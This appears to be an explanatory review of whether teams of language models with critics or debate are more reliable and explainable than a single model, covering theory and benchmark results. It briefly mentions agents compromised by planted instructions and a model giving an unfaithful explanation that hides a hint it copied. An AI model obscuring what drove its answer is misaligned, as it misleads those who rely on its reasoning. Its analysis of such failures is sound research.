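# Are Teams of Language Models with Critics More Reliable and Explainable Than One Large Model?

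## What is being compared

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in response to other text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most people use one model alone, typing a question and getting an answer. Since 2023, researchers and companies have also connected several models, or several copies of one model, to answer the same question, criticise one another's work and revise it. Each member of such a team is an agent, which is a language model with its own context (the text it works from), an instruction or role, and sometimes tools. A multi-agent system is any arrangement in which at least one agent reads what another wrote.

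People who build teams of language models with critics often claim that a team's output is more reliable and easier to explain than that of one large model. A team can improve on one of these without improving on the other. Both claims are also vague, because "team", "reliable", "explainable" and even "one large model" can each mean several things.

### From a single call to a team

In the simplest arrangement, a single call, the model receives the question and answers immediately. It can also write out intermediate steps first, a technique called chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model first calculates the third side, 13 cm, then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Such steps often raise accuracy. A model can be prompted to write them, and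 training by reward can lead it to write them unprompted. Longer chains use more tokens and so cost more.

Models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same question may produce different answers on different runs. In a majority vote, the model answers several times and a short program picks the most common answer. When the samples all come from one model, this is also called self-consistency. No sample influences another, so this is still one model working alone. Some studies define multi-agent systems more broadly. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) counts any system with more than one agent, including systems whose agents send their answers to an aggregator and never read one another's. Under that definition, a gain for "multi-agent" systems may have nothing to do with communication between agents.

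A model can also revise its own work when it is given its first answer and asked to check it. The reviewer is then the same model that made any mistakes, often with the mistaken reasoning still in its context.

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer separately, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares three layouts. In the decentralised layout, each agent reads all the other replies. In the sparse layout, it reads only some of them. In the centralised layout, one agent collects the replies and writes the updated response.

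A critic is an agent whose task is to find faults in another agent's work. *Critic-Guided Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reasoning for Reliable Mathematical Problem Solving* (Sharif and Rehman, 2026) describes a very simple version. A small model solves a school mathematics problem in three or four steps, and a second model, the validator, marks the steps and the final answer as right or wrong. If the validator finds a fault, it writes down what is wrong, and the first model tries again with that criticism in its prompt. In the paper's best set-up, the validator passed 1,029 of 1,319 solutions at the first attempt, 172 more at the second and 33 at the third. The validator's verdict is still a language model's opinion, unlike the result of an external check such as running a piece of code or putting a proof through a proof checker.

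Larger teams divide the work. *Agents that Matter* (2026) describes a centralised layout in which an orchestrator assigns subtasks to workers, exchanges findings with each of them over several rounds and assembles the final answer. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) presents a commercial system for financial analysis with more than fifty agents. A planner writes a plan and the criteria the result must meet, and the user approves the plan before work starts. Writers produce code, executors run it, and critics compare the output with the criteria. Any one critic can reject the output and send the work back for another attempt; after repeated rejections, the system consults the user. Running the code gives such a team an external check as well as critics, so a gain over a single model may come from either.

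### A debate, step by step

Later studies most often start from the form of debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023). Its main experiments used three copies of one model and two rounds of debate. One printed example is the problem 3 + 7 × 9 + 19 − 21 × 18, which simplifies to 3 + 63 + 19 − 378, or −293.

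| Agent | Writes in round 1 | Reads before round 2 | Writes in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 378 | The question, its own reply, and the replies with −351 and −357 | −293 |
| 2 | −351 | The question, its own reply, and the replies with 378 and −357 | −293 |
| 3 | −357 | The question, its own reply, and the replies with 378 and −351 | 19 |

In round 1, each agent sees only the question. A program then adds the other two agents' replies, including any reasoning, to each agent's context and asks for an updated answer. Agents would see each other's revisions only in a third round, but this debate stops after two. The program counts the final answers and returns −293, which two of the three agents gave. The debate took six calls to the model, compared with three for a vote on the first answers, and the prompts were longer in the second round than in the first.

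All three first answers were wrong, and no two agreed, so a vote after round 1 would have failed. The exchange corrected two of them. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that an exchange or a critic corrects, and the disruption rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. A debate raises the agents' average accuracy only when it corrects more answers than it makes wrong, and one example chosen as an illustration cannot show how often that happens.

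Small changes in a prompt's wording affect the course of a debate. Du and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for an update "based off" the other agents' opinion with one that offered the opinion as "additional advice", and the second led to longer debates. They also found their agents rather agreeable, perhaps because of training on human feedback. An agent that changes its answer because others gave a different one, whether or not they are right, is conforming, but in a transcript this can look the same as being persuaded.

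Papers count rounds differently. Du and colleagues count the initial, independent answers as round 1, while Choi and colleagues start counting after them. The debate above therefore has two rounds by Du's count and one by Choi's.

### The advocates' case

Du and colleagues compare debate to the way a careful person works. Someone who solves a problem by two methods gains confidence if the results match and looks again if they do not. A biographer checks each fact against several sources. On this view, separate agents make different mistakes, and their disagreements show where to look again. Gordon (2023) made an early public case for debate in the MIT News article *Multi-AI collaboration helps reasoning and factual accuracy in large language models*, crediting it with greater accountability as well as accuracy.

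Vijayaraghavan and colleagues argue by analogy with companies, which don't let accountants audit their own books. They object to single-agent systems because the model that does the work also decides whether it is finished. They propose a team with "common goals, but opposing incentives", in which the planner's role favours completeness, the executor's favours a practical solution and the critic's favours correctness. Critics can veto work, not just advise on it, because "errors should die in committee, not surface to users". Writers and critics run on models from different providers, which is meant to keep them from sharing blind spots.

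The argument for using several critics draws on the Swiss cheese model of accidents, which the psychologist James Reason devised for human organisations. In this model, every layer of defence has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. If each of two critics misses one error in ten, and their misses are independent, only one error in a hundred passes both. If they miss the same errors, one in ten still passes. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how common correlated errors are, meaning mistakes that different agents tend to make on the same items. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues assume independence in their calculation and call it an approximation.

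The argument about explanation is that a team has to write down much that a single model would leave inside its own computation. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues contrast the "opaque reasoning" of a single agent with a log that lets an auditor trace any figure in a report back through the agents and data that produced it. Chun, Elkins and Lee (2026), in *AgenticSimLaw*, stage a trial in which a prosecutor, a defender and a judge argue over whether a young offender will be rearrested within three years. The system records every speech, private strategy note and change in the judge's forecast. Sharif and Rehman likewise present their generator and critic as a step towards "reliable and interpretable reasoning systems", although their experiments measured only correctness.

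### What "robust" can mean

Most papers that call a team more robust or reliable mean that it gets more answers right on average. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that this leaves out much of what engineers in aviation or nuclear power mean by reliability. They measure consistency separately from accuracy, by running each task several times. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, the score for that task is (2p − 1)², and the overall score is the average over tasks. An agent that always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the rest has the same 50 per cent accuracy as one that succeeds in half of its runs on every task, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.

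Consistency can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 30 per cent of runs. A majority vote over five independent runs will be right only about 16 per cent of the time, but the consistency score will rise from 0.16 to about 0.45 because the vote gives the same wrong answer more often.

Rabanser and colleagues use "robustness" only for stable performance when conditions change, such as when a tool times out, a database returns its columns in another order, or a user rephrases the request. They measure it as accuracy under the disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. They also assess predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows). In tests of 15 models, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

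Their study leaves out deliberate attacks. This is a large omission for teams, because a faulty or hostile agent, or an instruction planted in a document, can influence the other agents through any message they exchange. A team may therefore be more accurate on average than a single model but no more consistent, and it may do worse than the single model when one of its members malfunctions or is compromised.

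### What "explainable" can mean

An explanation is plausible when a reader finds it convincing, and faithful when it describes what produced the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits the formal distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). The steps a model writes out are often plausible but not faithful.

Barez and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful explanation. First, the stated steps must matter to the answer, so that replacing one with its opposite would change the result. Second, the answer must depend on those steps and not on something the text never mentions. In the triangle example, a prompt might contain the false hint that the three sides add up to 32 cm. If a model copies 32 and never mentions the hint, its explanation is unfaithful. Third, the explanation must include every important cause,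 but not every internal computation. They treat soundness, or correct reasoning, as a further aim and not a strict condition, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

Teams bring in another property, traceability, which is the ability to find from the record which agent and which step caused an outcome. An example from Du and colleagues shows how this differs from faithfulness. Two agents count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Agent 2 gets the right total, 595, at once. Agent 1 begins with 225, moves to 560 after reading agent 2's solution, and in the third round writes 595 with the remark that it agrees with agent 2. The record shows where the right number came in, but not whether agent 2's arithmetic changed agent 1's answer or whether the repetition of 595 was enough. To find out, a researcher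 would have to alter the message, for instance by removing the arithmetic and leaving the number, and rerun the exchange.

The last, practical sense is whether a person can use the record to find a mistake or to judge better when to rely on the answer. A record can be too long to be useful for either purpose. Chun and colleagues claim less here than their talk of full auditability suggests. They found that the agents' stated confidence did not track accuracy, and they advise readers to treat the courtroom transcripts as plausible explanations, not as evidence that a verdict is correct.

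### Which single model?

"One large model" may mean one quick call, or the same model given as many tokens, calls or minutes as the team uses. The same team can do better than one of these baselines and worse than the other.

Sharif and Rehman compare up to three attempts, guided by a critic, with a single attempt. Accuracy was 73 to 80 per cent without criticism and 85 to 94 per cent with it, but the extra attempts alone could account for some of that gain. The validator that triggered the retries also supplied the score, so any wrong answer it accepted counted as a success. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues gave an invoice-matching task to a single leading model, which was right in 6 of 10 runs of one to two minutes each. Their team of models was right in 18 of 20 runs and took 4.2 minutes on average. When they asked the single model to check its own work, it changed three of five correct answers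 to wrong ones. They did not try a vote over several runs. They describe these baselines as illustrative, and so few runs of one task can hardly support a stronger claim.

Teams often use far more resources than the single model they are compared with. In Chun and colleagues' experiments, one courtroom debate used about 9,100 tokens and a single chain of thought used 500 to 800, so a vote among 11 to 18 chains would use as many tokens as the debate. Du and colleagues included a vote as a baseline and reported that debate beat it, but Choi and colleagues later attributed most of the gains from debate to the vote.

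A comparison at equal resource use needs to name the resource, because agents working in parallel save time but not tokens, and running code takes time but few tokens. In the sessions where critics in Vijayaraghavan and colleagues' system triggered corrections, retries used 38.6 per cent of the credits charged to customers and 21.8 per cent of the processing time.

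## What theory says communication can add

Agents can vote without communicating, so most theoretical work compares communication with a vote. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with a probability of 70 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least three agents are, which happens about 84 per cent of the time (30.9 per cent for exactly three, 36.0 per cent for four and 16.8 per cent for five). If four agents copy the fifth, all five are right or wrong together, and the vote is right only 70 per cent of the time.

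Most teams fall in between. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bounds the vote's error using an effective number of voters, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their answers, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.7 independent voters. With a correlation of 0.2, five agents are equivalent to 2.8 independent voters, and even a thousand are equivalent to slightly fewer than five.

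Separate runs of one model may not make independent mistakes. The 84 per cent figure holds only if the model has a 70 per cent chance of answering each question correctly. If it instead gets the same 70 out of 100 questions right on every run, voting among its runs does not improve its accuracy.

Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough vote will almost always pick the right answer if each agent is more likely to give it than any other answer. When a question has more than two possible answers, this can hold even if each agent is right well under half the time. If a wrong answer is the most likely, adding voters makes the result worse.

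### Debate as counting

Choi and colleagues study what debate adds to a vote by representing each agent as a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. The agent's chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total, which they call the agent's belief. An agent with 7 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one is right 70 per cent of the time. Formally, the numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The agent draws a set of probabilities from this distribution, then uses them to draw an answer. In each round of debate, the agent counts how many agents, itself included, gave each answer in the previous round, and adds that count to the answer's number.

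If five agents each start with 7 and 3 and all read one another, on average 3.5 of their first answers are right and 1.5 are wrong. Adding these to each agent's numbers gives 10.5 and 4.5, so the share of the right answer is still 70 per cent on average. In any one debate the share does move, rising to 73 per cent if four answers are right, for example, or falling to 60 per cent if two are. A quantity that moves at random but whose expected next value always equals its present one is a martingale. Choi and colleagues compare the process to Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. The early draws have a lasting effect on the mixture, but they favour neither colour on average.

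The theorem concerns each agent's belief, so the final vote can still get worse. In this example, the vote is right 84 per cent of the time on the first answers and 83 per cent of the time after one exchange, because the exchange shifts all five agents together, whether towards the right answer or away from it. If the agents start instead with 0.7 and 0.3, their peers' answers far outweigh their own first opinion. The vote after one exchange is then right 78 per cent of the time, although each agent is still right 70 per cent of the time.

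The proof requires an agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This is true of copies of one language model that start alike and all read one another. For mixed teams, Choi and colleagues prove a similar result about the group as a whole. Their theoretical model also assumes that every answer has the same weight, however good the argument for it, and that no agent thinks the question through again. Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of their agents hardly changed from round to round. This fits the theoretical model, but it would also fit any other process in which corrections and new mistakes cancel out.

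### What could tip the balance

In one experiment, Choi and colleagues biased the debate toward right answers by locking an agent's answer as soon as it was right. Wrong answers could still change, so right ones accumulated. This method needs the answer key, so it only indicates how much a debate could gain if no agent ever gave up a right answer. Other researchers have looked for signals that don't require the key.

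Communication could help by letting agents share how confident they are. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have each agent rate its certainty from 0 to 10, and their model weights each answer by this rating. They prove that the expected belief in the right answer then rises, provided that confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. Suppose that, for the agents that start with 7 and 3, each right answer adds 1.2 and each wrong one 0.8. The expected belief then rises from 70 to about 73 per cent in one round. With the weights reversed, it would fall. Language models often express high confidence in wrong answers, so Zhu and colleagues train their agents to rate their certainty more accurately.

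They also suggest starting the debate with more varied answers, by sampling ten and keeping the five that differ most from each other. This makes the right answer more likely to be among them, but it may also remove duplicates of the right answer, which would then lose its majority. Their proof assumes that more varied first answers never make a debate less likely to succeed, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

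Liu and colleagues add private critique, in which an agent reads its peers' responses and also adds points based on its own assessment of them. Expected belief in the right answer rises if this assessment gives that answer a larger share of the new points than it already holds. Suppose the agents with 7 of their 10 points on the right answer count five answers as before, then distribute five more points by critique. If an average of 4 of these go to the right answer, expected belief rises from 70 to 72.5 per cent (14.5 of 20 points). If only 3 do, it falls to 67.5 per cent.

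The same advantage moves belief less in each later round because the totals keep growing. The agents have also read more of the same text, so their answers become more alike and the effective number of voters shrinks. Liu and colleagues argue that this is why debates often improve at first and then decline.

Both replies are consistent with the martingale theorem. Each replaces one of the theorem's assumptions with the assumption that something in the exchange already distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Experiments are needed to test whether confidence or critique does this.

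Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, use a different model and reach a more favourable result. They suppose that an agent's response depends on a latent concept, meaning its interpretation of the task. For example, one agent might take a case as a medical problem and another as a legal one. Each agent treats its peers' responses as evidence about which concept is true. For every concept, it multiplies the prior probability by the probability of the question and of each response under that concept. Hu and colleagues prove that debate beats a vote on the first answers, given several assumptions. The two most important are that at least one first response fits the true concept better than it fits any other concept, and that the responses are independent of one another given the concept.

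An agent can reach the wrong conclusion if it treats responses as independent when they share a mistake. Suppose two concepts are equally probable at the start, ignoring any evidence from the question itself. One response is three times as likely under the true concept as under the false one, and two others are each twice as likely under the false one. An agent that treats the responses as independent multiplies these ratios and gets odds of 3 to 4, so its belief in the true concept is 43 per cent. That is higher than the 20 per cent it would have reached without the good response, but it still favours the false concept. If the two misleading responses come from one shared mistake, they should count as a single piece of evidence, and the odds should be 3 to 2 in favour of the true concept.

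*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the same kind of model to explain how correlated responses can entrench a shared misconception. Hu and colleagues accept that copying or strong shared biases would violate their assumption. In their own tests, debate beat the vote in most comparisons. One exception was the small model Llama 3.1 8B on BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning tasks, where accuracy was 74.0 per cent after debate and 81.8 per cent for the vote.

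Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that the two theories describe different situations. Debate is neutral when the agents are alike and corrective when one of them contributes a good answer that the others lack. In their system, a leading agent consults others only if the token probabilities in its own answer indicate doubt. They prove that this improves accuracy, assuming that a good suggestion helps and that consultation without one does no harm on average. A difference between the agents would not be enough by itself, since it could also push their beliefs toward a wrong answer.

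### Messages made from the same evidence

A separate line of argument asks how much information a message can contain. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, let Y stand for the right answer, C for everything in a single agent's context and M for the messages that the members of a team pass on. If the team produces M from C alone, perhaps with some randomness, then

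I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C).

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the rule is called the data processing inequality. It holds because anyone who has C could write the same messages and then use the team's method for turning them into an answer. That person can therefore always match the team's accuracy, and may exceed it by using information the messages leave out.

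The inequality is about the best possible use of C, with no limit on tokens. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered texts, so Tran and Kiela introduce an effective context, which is what remains of C after deletions, noise or distractions. The messages cannot contain more information about the answer than C does, but they can contain more than the effective context. For example, suppose a single model reads a 200-page contract and misses an exception on page 140. In a team, ten agents read 20 pages each, and one of them reports the exception to the agent that writes the answer. Tran and Kiela predict that a single agent's advantage will shrink as it gets worse at using its context, and they test this in experiments with a fixed budget for reasoning.

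Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, extends the argument to agents that each hold private evidence. If that evidence adds no information about the answer beyond what all the agents share, communication between them cannot add any either. The simplest case is a team of agents that all receive the same prompt.

*PACE* gives an example of the opposite case. Three agents each hold one random bit, and the right answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. An agent that knows only one or two of the bits can only guess, because any missing bit can change the answer, but an agent that knows all three can be certain. Evidence can therefore be useless until all of it is combined, and someone who examined the agents only in pairs would wrongly conclude that communication could not help them.

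Even when evidence is split among the agents, communication helps only if they share what they know and at least one of them combines it correctly. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, all the agents disclosed all their private facts on only 6 per cent of items, and a single model call given all the evidence was far more accurate than any team. A team has an advantage from pooling evidence only where one model cannot hold all of it or is not allowed to see it.

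### Limited computation

These information results describe an ideal reader who draws every conclusion the evidence permits. A real model does limited computation and may fail to work out an answer that its prompt fully determines. In the arithmetic debate by Du and colleagues, the replies added no information about the result beyond what was in the question, but two agents corrected their answers after reading them.

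Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states this limit explicitly. Extra computation on the same evidence can help such a model, and communication is one way to use it. The theorem on redundant evidence therefore does not imply that debate does worse than a vote with the same amount of computation.

The computation used for a debate could instead go to more samples or longer thinking. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many single answers use as many tokens as a debate between K agents over T rounds, counting the first answers as round 1. The number is KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)s, where s is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call. For three agents and two rounds, with prompts as long as the answers, this is nine, so the fair comparison for this debate is a vote of nine answers. On a yes-or-no question where each independent answer is right 70 per cent of the time, a vote of three is right 78 per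 cent of the time and a vote of nine 90 per cent.

*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) models agents as Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with a limited context and a number of layers that does not grow with the length of the input. It derives nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the resources a multi-agent system needs. However, these bounds apply to what some suitable network could compute, and a trained model may use the messages it receives much less effectively.

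### When a step helps

Whatever the mechanism, the effect of a step on accuracy depends on the recovery rate, r, and the disruption rate, d. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong before the step. The step then corrects a share e × r of all answers and spoils a share (1 − e) × d. It raises accuracy only if er is greater than (1 − e)d, which rearranges to

e > d / (r + d).

The inequality applies to both a round of debate and a critic followed by a revision, because it depends only on whether the answers are right before and after the step. With a recovery rate of 30 per cent and a disruption rate of 10 per cent, the step helps only if more than 10/40, or 25 per cent, of the answers were wrong to begin with.

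| Of 1,000 answers | Accuracy 70% before | Accuracy 80% before |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the step | 300 | 200 |
| Corrected (30% of these) | 90 | 60 |
| Right before the step | 700 | 800 |
| Spoiled (10% of these) | 70 | 80 |
| Net change in right answers | +20 | −20 |

The requirement becomes much harder to meet as models improve. Reitich (2026) calculates in *Correction and Corruption* that at 95 per cent accuracy the recovery rate must be more than 19 times the disruption rate. At that accuracy, a step that makes more than about 5 per cent of right answers wrong lowers accuracy overall, even if it corrects every wrong answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions* (2026) describes this as a base-rate effect, especially relevant to reasoning models that already answer most questions correctly.

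If both rates stay constant, repeating the step moves accuracy towards r / (r + d), as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves for debate. In the example this limit is 75 per cent, so accuracy that starts at 70 per cent rises to 72 and then 73.2 per cent, while accuracy that starts at 80 per cent falls to 78 and then 76.8 per cent. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives a similar limit for a model that repeatedly revises its own work.

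In practice the rates depend on the task and on which model advises which. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 worked solutions by another small model, Mistral, on 500 arithmetic problems. Llama corrected 40 per cent of its wrong answers but spoiled 27 per cent of its right ones, and its accuracy fell from 84 to 67 per cent. When Mistral received Llama's solutions instead, it corrected 80 per cent and spoiled 6 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 35 to 85 per cent. Reitich also warns against treating a critic's verdicts as recoveries, because rightly rejecting an answer may not lead to a correct one.

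The inequality compares an agent's answers before and after a step, but a team could also take a vote and stop there. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the difference between debate and vote into three parts. Debate gains when it recovers a right answer that lost the vote or finds one that no agent had proposed, and it loses when it overturns a right vote. Suppose the vote gets 750 of 1,000 questions right. On another 150, a right answer is proposed but loses the vote, and on the remaining 100, no agent proposes one. A debate that recovers 20 per cent of the 150, finds 5 per cent of the 100 and overturns 4 per cent of the 750 gains 35 right answers and loses 30.

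### Three routes to a gain

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi identifies three conditions under which communication can raise accuracy: evidence split among the agents, an external check, and errors that are less correlated. The example of the three bits illustrates split evidence. Similarly, hospital departments that are not allowed to share their full files could still exchange the findings relevant to a diagnosis.

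An external check mainly lowers the disruption rate. Suppose a set of tests accepts 90 per cent of the revisions that correct an answer and 20 per cent of those that spoil one, and the system keeps the original answer whenever the tests reject a revision. The recovery rate in the example falls from 30 to 27 per cent, but the disruption rate falls from 10 to 2 per cent and the threshold from 25 to about 7 per cent. At 80 per cent accuracy, the revision step now gains a net 38 correct answers per 1,000 instead of losing 20. A single model can also revise its work and run the tests, so a fair comparison gives it the same check.

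A team has more effective voters when its agents' errors are less correlated. Five copies of one model, whose errors might have a correlation of 0.5, would be equivalent to 1.7 independent voters. If using different models lowered the correlation to 0.2, five agents would be equivalent to 2.8. A simple vote among different models gets the same benefit, so communication adds to it only if the agents use their disagreements to work out who is right. Lower correlation also doesn't guarantee a better vote. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi mixed two small models in an exploratory test, the correlation fell by 0.175 but the accuracy of the vote rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

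## Debate and single models on questions with known answers

Many benchmarks consist of questions with one accepted answer, such as sums, school mathematics problems and multiple-choice exams. A team and a single model can answer the same questions, and a program can count how many each gets right. Deciding how much computation to allow the single model is harder.

### The first gains and their cost

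In 2023, Du and colleagues ran debates on gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, with three agents and two rounds. On 100 arithmetic problems, one agent alone got 67 per cent right and debate got 82 per cent. Debate raised the score from 77 to 85 per cent on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and from 64 to 71 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Debate also beat a single agent that reviewed its own answer, which scored 72 per cent on arithmetic, 75 on GSM8K and 58 on MMLU.

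A majority vote scored 69 per cent on arithmetic and 81 per cent on GSM8K. Debate's lead over the vote was large on arithmetic but about the size of the margin of error on GSM8K. Du and colleagues left the vote out on MMLU because, they wrote, individual responses were hard to compare. That is true of the biographies they also tested, but MMLU questions are multiple choice, so a program can easily count the answers.

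The vote also used fewer tokens than the debate. By the token formula from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, a debate of this size uses about as many tokens as nine single answers, so the fair comparison would be with a vote over nine answers, not three.

### Debate against a vote

Choi and colleagues compared debates among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with a vote on the copies' first answers. The debate scores below come from the version of the debate in which every copy reads all the others' answers, after two rounds of revision.

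| Benchmark | One agent (%) | Debate (%) | Vote on first answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 |
| MMLU, formal logic | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 |
| HellaSwag (how a text continues) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 |
| HH-RLHF (which reply people prefer) | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 |
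| Average | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |

The vote's lead in the average comes from the two mathematical benchmarks. Without arithmetic, debate and the vote both average 73 per cent. On arithmetic, debate did worse than one agent, although Du and colleagues had found a large gain there. The average fell with longer debates, to 71.1 per cent after three rounds of revision and 70.5 per cent after five.

With Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, a single agent averaged 62.0 per cent, compared with 69.3 for debate and 72.4 for the vote. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, debate and the vote were level on both benchmarks that Choi and colleagues tried.

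These votes used five answers. The two-round debates took 15 calls and, by the token formula, used about as many tokens as 35 single answers if prompts are as long as answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that a baseline that uses fewer tokens can rule out a gain but not establish one. If a vote over five answers does as well as the debate, the single model has matched the team with fewer tokens. Where debate led, as on CommonsenseQA, a vote over 35 answers might have caught up.

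Choi and colleagues also tried to improve the debate. In one version, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. In another, they adopted the majority answer 30 per cent of the time. Both versions raised the two-round average to about 76 per cent, still slightly below the vote. Using the answer key to lock in right answers raised the average to 83 per cent after five rounds, so the agents produced right answers that the ordinary debate and the vote failed to select.

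Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, gave the single model more answers to vote on. They tested 23 models with downloadable weights, ranging from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. In each debate, three copies of a model answered and then revised their answers twice, producing nine answers in all. The comparison was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model.

On MMLU, one agent averaged 69.9 per cent, debate 76.5 and the vote 76.8. On GSM8K, the scores were 87.9, 91.2 and 91.0. On arithmetic, all three methods scored about 91 per cent. On CommonsenseQA, debate scored 78.3 per cent and the vote 80.6, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Debate also took 1.6 times as long as the vote. It used 3.4 times as many tokens, because agents reread one another's answers.

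The debates corrected more mistakes than they introduced. Ferreira and colleagues found that agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6 per cent of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0 per cent. In a separate test with mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6 to 87.2 per cent after the first exchange, then stayed flat. These results are better than the neutral drift in Choi and colleagues' theorem, but voting on the same number of independent answers did as well.

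Ferreira and colleagues also found an error in their first results. Some debates grew too long for the models to process, so agents returned empty final answers, which counted as wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate initially seemed 1.8 points worse than voting. After they reran the affected debates with room for more text, the difference was 0.06 points. Other studies could understate the accuracy of long debates for the same reason.

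### Agreement on wrong answers

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted all the tokens in a test on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In the debate, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B answered and then revised twice, getting 56.7 per cent right with about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote over 16 answers got 58.1 per cent right with about 14,000. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in the vote's favour to 3.5 points in debate's, so debate could still have a modest advantage.

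In a control run, agents read messages about other questions instead of their peers' answers. Accuracy was 55.0 per cent, only 1.7 percentage points lower than in the real debate. Much of debate's benefit may therefore come from giving each agent another attempt, whatever the messages contain.

Debate had a much larger effect on agreement. After debate, all five agents gave the same wrong answer on 16.4 per cent of the questions (41 of 250), compared with 2.4 per cent (6 of 250) for five independent answers. Du and colleagues had already noticed that their agents could settle on a wrong answer and confidently affirm it. A user who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability would accept more wrong answers after a debate than from independent answers, even if average accuracy were the same.

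### One long chain of thought

A single model can also use its budget to think for longer. Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two benchmarks that require combining several facts, and another language model graded the answers. They tested models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families.

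They compared the single agent with five team designs:

- **Sequential:** a planner breaks the question into steps, and workers solve them in order.
- **Subtasks:** workers solve separate parts of the question in parallel.
- **Roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic each work on the whole question.
- **Debate:** two agents answer separately and then criticise each other.
- **Ensemble:** several agents answer separately, and a judge picks one answer.

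In the first four designs, a final agent combines the results. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over both benchmarks and all models.

| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
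| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Four of the five designs beat the single agent at 100 tokens, a budget that Tran and Kiela consider too small for any useful reasoning. At 500 tokens and above, the single agent had the best average, but it led debate by less than a point at 5,000 and 10,000 tokens. The sequential design stayed about four points behind.

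Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the table's data, was an exception. On MuSiQue, its debates scored higher than its single agent at every budget of 500 tokens or more. At 5,000 tokens, for example, debate scored 47.0 per cent and the single agent 41.9 per cent. Part of this gap came from the single agent's prompt. When Tran and Kiela asked the single agent to consider ambiguities and possible interpretations before answering, it reached 45.5 per cent. The margins of error also overlapped.

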